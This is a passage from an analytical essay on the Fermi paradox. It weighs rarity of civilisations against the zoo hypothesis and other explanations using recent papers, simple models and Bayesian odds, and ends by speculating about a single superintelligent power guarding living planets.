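Quiet expansion also weakens Ivliev's evidence for rarity. If one civilisation sent a single 10-kilogram probe to each star, the Solar System would contain one small, possibly dormant object, and nobody has searched closely enough to find it. The lack of observed artefacts is therefore almost no evidence against a single careful civilisation, although Ivliev says it is informative even if expansion is quiet.

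Ivliev's argument is much stronger against the idea that many civilisations have crossed the threshold, because only one would have to leave something we would have noticed. If there have been anything like Garrett's 100 million civilisations, almost none can have crossed it. That could mean that superintelligence usually destroys everything, as Garrett fears, but Ivliev's argument would apply just as well if civilisations failed for some other reason, or if hardly any had ever existed.

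## 2024 to 2026: choosing between rarity and non-interference

Ivliev settled on rarity after weighing four explanations. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, had already narrowed the long list of explanations to two. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch called this choice "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing" and thought humanity might be able to settle it within half a century.

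### How the list shrinks to two

They start from the same facts as Hart and Viewing. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) goes through the explanations they reject:

- Interstellar travel is impossible. But known physics would let us send a payload to another star this century, and even slow craft have had time to cross the Galaxy. At Voyager 1's 17 kilometres a second, the crossing takes about 1.8 billion years.
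- Civilisations die too soon. This would have to be true of every one of them.
- Settlement leaves gaps, and we live in one. They accept the mathematics but find it implausible that nobody came here in 4 billion years.
- Aliens do not want to expand or be heard. They reply that any such tendency must vary from one civilisation to another.

The last reply turns Hart's objection into a statistical argument. Suppose the urge to expand follows a bell curve, and only civilisations more than four standard deviations above the average, about one in 32,000, act on it. Ten civilisations would almost certainly include none of these, but a million would include about 30. The more civilisations there have been, the harder it is to explain the absence of expansionist ones by temperament. This argument assumes the curve has no cut-off. If a physical limit stops even the most ambitious civilisation, a larger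 number of civilisations would not make expansion more likely.

The zoo hypothesis, that civilisations deliberately hide from us, remains a candidate even though it also requires them to behave uniformly. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) quotes Crawford and Schulze-Makuch's own objections that the civilisations would have to follow a common rule and hide their waste heat, their debris and the planets they live on. They keep the hypothesis because they consider the other explanations worse. It is inconsistent to reject those explanations for requiring uniformity and then accept a zoo run by many independent civilisations, but a single power enforcing the rule would avoid the problem.

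They also consider Amri Wandel's suggestion that, if aliens care only about technological societies, they need to have stayed out of sight for just a few centuries or millennia. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that someone must have kept settlers off Earth for its entire history, because otherwise "it wouldn't be us, but them, living here now".

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch disagree about which answer is right. In statements to Universe Today, reproduced in *After all of this time searching for aliens* (2024), Crawford says that extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely not to exist than to be hiding. Schulze-Makuch favours the zoo hypothesis. He cannot believe that humanity is so rare, and he thinks some of the many reports of unidentified aerial phenomena might be genuine, though he concedes that they cannot support "a true scientific argument". He thinks proof might come within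 15 years and has bet Crawford a bottle of whisky on it.

His first reason relies on the Copernican principle, which can mislead. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, the astronomers David Kipping and Geraint Lewis give the example of liquid water. Before anyone had observed other planets, the principle would have suggested that most have liquid water on the surface, because ours does. We now know that most don't, and that we could hardly have arisen on a planet without surface water. The principle works better for things our existence does not depend on, such as Neptune-like planets, which have turned out to be very common.

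### Crawford's turn towards rarity

The 2024 argument left the zoo hypothesis as the only way to explain how the Galaxy could be full of civilisations. In 2026 Crawford repeated the choice between the zoo hypothesis and rarity, but added that the zoo hypothesis also seemed incompatible with common civilisations, because there is no reason to expect many of them to obey the same rules. He concluded that optimistic answers to the Drake equation are misplaced, probably because at least one of the biological steps is very improbable.

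This does not rule out the zoo hypothesis, because his objection applies only if many independent civilisations are maintaining the zoo. Very few civilisations might have arisen, and one of them might be guarding us. Both remaining explanations then require civilisations to be rare, but they differ on whether any is within reach.

Crawford has also become less confident about the timetable. The estimate of half a century assumed a strong commitment to exploration, including searches for artefacts and telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of distant planets. Finding only lifeless planets would count against the zoo hypothesis, because the civilisations it proposes must have evolved somewhere. Finding planets with rich life but no technology would still be consistent with either rarity or non-interference, even though Crawford thinks a planet like the Earth could produce technological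 species dozens of times over a billion years. He now suggests that settling the question may require sending probes to such planets, and he expects the whole programme to take decades and perhaps centuries.

### Gaps in settlement

The elimination works only if the rejected explanations require every civilisation to behave alike. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis proposed a model meant to avoid that assumption, based on percolation theory, which describes how a liquid seeps through porous rock. Ships can reach only nearby stars, and each new colony either becomes a coloniser, with probability P, or stays at home for good. If P is below a critical value, the expansion always dies out. If P is slightly above it, settlement continues without end but leaves large gaps behind colonies that have stopped. On a cubic grid, where each star has six neighbours, the critical value is about 0.31.

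The gaps shrink quickly as P rises. A star stays empty if none of its six neighbours is a coloniser, which happens to about one star in 64 at P = 0.5 and one in a million at P = 0.9. The explanation therefore allows colonies to differ in their motives, but it requires P to be close to the critical value for every civilisation that expands. Self-replicating probes would raise P towards 1. More civilisations also mean fewer gaps. If ten of them expand independently and each misses half the stars, only about one star in 1,000 is missed by all ten.

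Landis's model also requires that colonies that choose not to expand never change their minds, which Hart would have found hard to believe. Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2019 and let the stars move. Kipping and Lewis note that settlers in the 2019 model fill the Galaxy within about a billion years, even if they travel at only 30 kilometres a second, because the stars carry settlements with them. But if settlements die out, the Galaxy can reach a balance in which some regions are inhabited and others are empty.

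We could be living in one of the empty regions. This explanation requires only that settlements have limited lifetimes, not that civilisations share a motive. It explains the absence of settlers in the recent past better than their absence throughout the Earth's history. If settlers reached a given planet at random, on average once every billion years, the chance that none came in 4 billion years is e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent. If they came only once every 10 billion years, the chance is 67 per cent. A brief settlement hundreds of millions of years ago might also have left no trace that geologists would recognise. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch therefore have reason to doubt that we live in a gap, but they have not ruled it out.

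### Growth that cannot last

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed the "sustainability solution" in 2009. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* summarises it as the idea that rapidly expanding civilisations may collapse because exponential growth is unsustainable, while slowly expanding ones survive. The premise that exponential growth is unsustainable is sound, because if humanity's energy use grew by 1 per cent a year from today's 20 trillion watts, it would match the output of all the Galaxy's stars in about 5,600 years. No ship could have travelled more than 5,600 light years by then.

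Every civilisation faces this limit whatever its motives, which makes it a better common cause than contemplation. But it limits the rate of growth, and even very slow growth can fill the Galaxy. To spread from one star to 100 billion in 10 million years, a civilisation has to double the number of stars it has settled only once every 270,000 years, which is growth of 0.00025 per cent a year. For the Galaxy to remain unfilled after 5 billion years, the doubling time would have to exceed 137 million years. The explanation therefore works only if every lasting civilisation expands about 500 times more slowly than one that fills the Galaxy in 10 million years. Fast-growing civilisations that collapse only after colonising the Galaxy do not save the explanation, because they would have reached the Earth before collapsing.

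The need to live sustainably might instead produce a shared ethic. Erik Geslin, who teaches interactive media in Norway, told Leonard David of Space.com that the Great Silence "may not reflect absence, but refusal". He suggests that a civilisation capable of interstellar travel may have moved beyond conquest, excess and ecological self-destruction. Under the zoo hypothesis, that would give different civilisations a common reason not to interfere with us, although a civilisation could live sustainably and still seek contact.

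### A technological plateau

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astrophysicist Robin Corbet seeks a middle ground between an empty Galaxy and one crowded with civilisations that hide. He proposes that technology levels off far short of the ability to enclose a star, and that a modest number of civilisations have reached that limit. He uses 100,000 as an example, which is midway between one and 10 billion on a logarithmic scale. He sees signs that progress is already slowing in less disruptive patents and papers, slower improvement in computer chips, and falling energy use per person in the United States since 1979. These trends cover only a few decades on one planet, so they are weak evidence that all civilisations face such a limit.

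A physical limit would apply to all civilisations, whatever they want. Kipping and Lewis still call a universal ceiling contrived, because it would have to lie not far above our own level. A ceiling also would not stop self-replicating probes, so Corbet needs a motive as well, and he suggests boredom and fear. He argues that after a civilisation has met about 100 others at the same level, meeting another is not worth the risk that its probes turn dangerous. If the probes advance at a thousandth of light speed, it would meet the hundredth after about 1.9 million years, some 1,800 light years from home.

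By then it has explored roughly 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy. If all 100,000 civilisations did the same, an average star would lie within range of about 100 of them, so probes from at least one should have reached us. Corbet acknowledges that civilisations may detect one another's stray radio signals first and then see little reason to send probes.

He admits that the weakest part of his argument may be that it needs every civilisation to refrain from large-scale exploration. If each civilisation lasts 2 million years, about 500 million have existed over the Galaxy's history, and the argument fails if even one of them was neither bored nor afraid and kept exploring. The plateau can therefore explain the lack of enormous engineering projects even if civilisations behave differently, but it can explain the lack of probes only if they all behave alike.

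Unlike most of its rivals, the proposal makes a prediction that astronomers can soon test. If 100,000 civilisations are spread evenly through the Galaxy's disc, about ten should lie within 650 light years of Earth. The Square Kilometre Array, a telescope now under construction, might detect radio leakage like the Earth's at that distance.

### Crowded or nearly empty

Kipping and Lewis doubt that a search will find a moderately populated Galaxy. They treat the Galaxy as a fixed number of places where a civilisation could exist. Let λ be the rate at which civilisations appear in an empty place, divided by the rate at which they disappear from an occupied one. When births and deaths balance, the occupied fraction is

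F = λ ÷ (1 + λ)

If λ is 0.001, about 0.1 per cent of the places have a civilisation. If λ is 1, half of them do, and if it is 1,000, nearly all do. Since λ could take any value across an enormous range, the fraction F is probably close to zero or one. Kipping and Lewis borrow an analogy from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone adds an unknown chemical to many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, because a result near half would mean that small differences between the beakers happened to matter.

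They argue that a full Galaxy conflicts with what we observe. A search of 10,000 stars can therefore be expected to succeed only if λ lies between roughly 10⁻⁴ and 1. The probability of that depends on how small λ could be, which nobody knows. If every tenfold range from 10⁻³⁰ to 1 is equally likely, the probability is 13 per cent, because the band covers four of the 30 powers of ten. If the lower limit is 10⁻¹⁰, it is 40 per cent.

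The argument is weaker against Corbet's Galaxy than against one that is half full. With 100,000 civilisations among 100 billion stars, F is one in a million. Under Kipping and Lewis's assumption, F is as likely to lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ as between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²⁵. A modest population therefore needs no special tuning, though it is not especially likely either.

The Galaxy could still be full if something prevents us from noticing. Kipping and Lewis find the zoo hypothesis contrived, for much the same reasons as Forgan. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that they also assume a full universe would be full of observers. If whatever fills the universe leaves no observers, nobody could find themselves there, so their argument does not directly apply.

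*The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint posted in July that has not been peer reviewed, offers another explanation for why we might not detect other civilisations even if there are many. It argues that we cannot detect advanced intelligences because they have undergone an "unconstrained transcension". This differs slightly from the zoo hypothesis because such beings would not need to be hiding on purpose. But like Smart's version of transcension, it can explain the silence only if every advanced civilisation goes the same way and leaves nothing detectable behind.

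### What a discovery would do to the odds

Both rarity and non-interference predict silence, so further silence does little to show which is right. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) divides the zoo hypothesis into a testable version and an untestable one, in which an advanced civilisation deliberately hides, and sets the untestable version aside. But concealment may be imperfect. If a hidden civilisation had a 2 per cent chance in any decade of making a mistake we would notice, 50 more years of silence would lower the odds that it exists by about 10 per cent.

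Schulze-Makuch's version is easier to test, because he expects accidents that better sensors will expose. If he thinks the zoo hypothesis, if true, has an even chance of being proved within 15 years, he should halve his odds on it if the bet ends without proof.

Evidence outside the control of any civilization avoiding contact with us would be more useful. Arkhipov particles, which are small pieces of alien debris, are one candidate. In an example with invented figures, the odds of non-interference against rarity start at 1 to 20, and a search of lunar soil would find such debris with probability 0.2 under non-interference and 0.001 under rarity.

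- After a detection, the odds are (1 ÷ 20) × (0.2 ÷ 0.001) = 10, or 10 to 1 in favour of non-interference.
- After a null result, they are (1 ÷ 20) × (0.8 ÷ 0.999) = 0.04, or 1 to 25.

Although a detection would reverse the odds, a null result would hardly change them, because the search would probably find nothing whichever explanation is correct. Lowering the odds tenfold would take about ten independent null results of the same quality.

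A detection is stronger evidence against rarity the more surprising it would be if civilisations are rare. Even if they are rare, a few that died long ago could have left debris, and a laboratory might mistake a natural grain for an artificial one.

| Chance of a detection under rarity | Odds on non-interference after a detection | Odds after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 25 |
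| 0.01 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 25 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 24 |

The 0.2 is also doubtful because it depends on many spacefaring civilisations having existed, and Crawford now thinks that a zoo is incompatible with civilisations being common. If the zoo's keepers are the only other civilisation ever to have existed, there may be hardly more debris under non-interference than under rarity, and the test would be much less able to distinguish the two.

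### One rare takeover and one rule

The two accounts can also be combined. A takeover by superintelligence that leads to expansion might be so rare that it has happened only once within reach of us. The resulting power might then protect living planets and hide from their inhabitants, needing nobody's agreement because it would be the only power. Barlow also considered a single power in charge, and suspected that the zoo hypothesis is unpopular partly because "it compromises human dignity".

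The combined account avoids the problem of uniform motives but needs more assumptions. Suppose there is an even chance that such a power has reached our region, and that one power in 20 would preserve the Earth and hide. Our observations rule out the other 19, which would have used the planet or shown themselves. That leaves a probability of 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, that a hidden power is preserving the Earth, compared with 0.5 that no power has reached our region. The odds of a hidden power are again 1 to 20, and they fall further if it might have abandoned the rule.

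Such a power would also have to decide what to do if we were about to build an expanding superintelligence of our own. Our machines could strip other living planets or challenge the power itself. It could respond in four ways:

1. It stops us beforehand, perhaps secretly. This breaks the rule of non-interference.
2. It lets the takeover happen and confines the machines to the Solar System. Other reserves stay safe, but ours may not survive.
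3. It contacts us and sets terms, which ends the secrecy.
4. It lets the machines expand and gives up its sole control.

The fourth response is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. If the power had let earlier civilisations expand, several powers would now share the Galaxy, and they would all have to agree to leave us alone. A power that has kept sole control must have been willing to stop any rivals. Non-interference therefore cannot be that power's highest rule, and it protects living planets only until something on them threatens to spread.

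The first three responses also require guards close to us. News of the first electronic computers of the 1940s can have travelled only about 80 light years, so a guard more than 40 light years away could not have learned of them and got even a radio message back to us by now. If superintelligence can follow within a century or so of the first computers, the guards must be in or near the Solar System, where we might find them.

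The combined account therefore predicts that machines from Earth will never spread freely among the stars. If the power had a 95 per cent chance of stopping them and they spread anyway, the odds on its existence would fall from 1 to 20 to 1 to 400. If such machines were never built, that would be much weaker evidence for the power, since war, regulation or technical difficulty could also explain it. Humanity also could not rely on the power for protection. It could confine a dangerous superintelligence to the Solar System without saving the people there, and a strict rule of non-interference would forbid it to save them.
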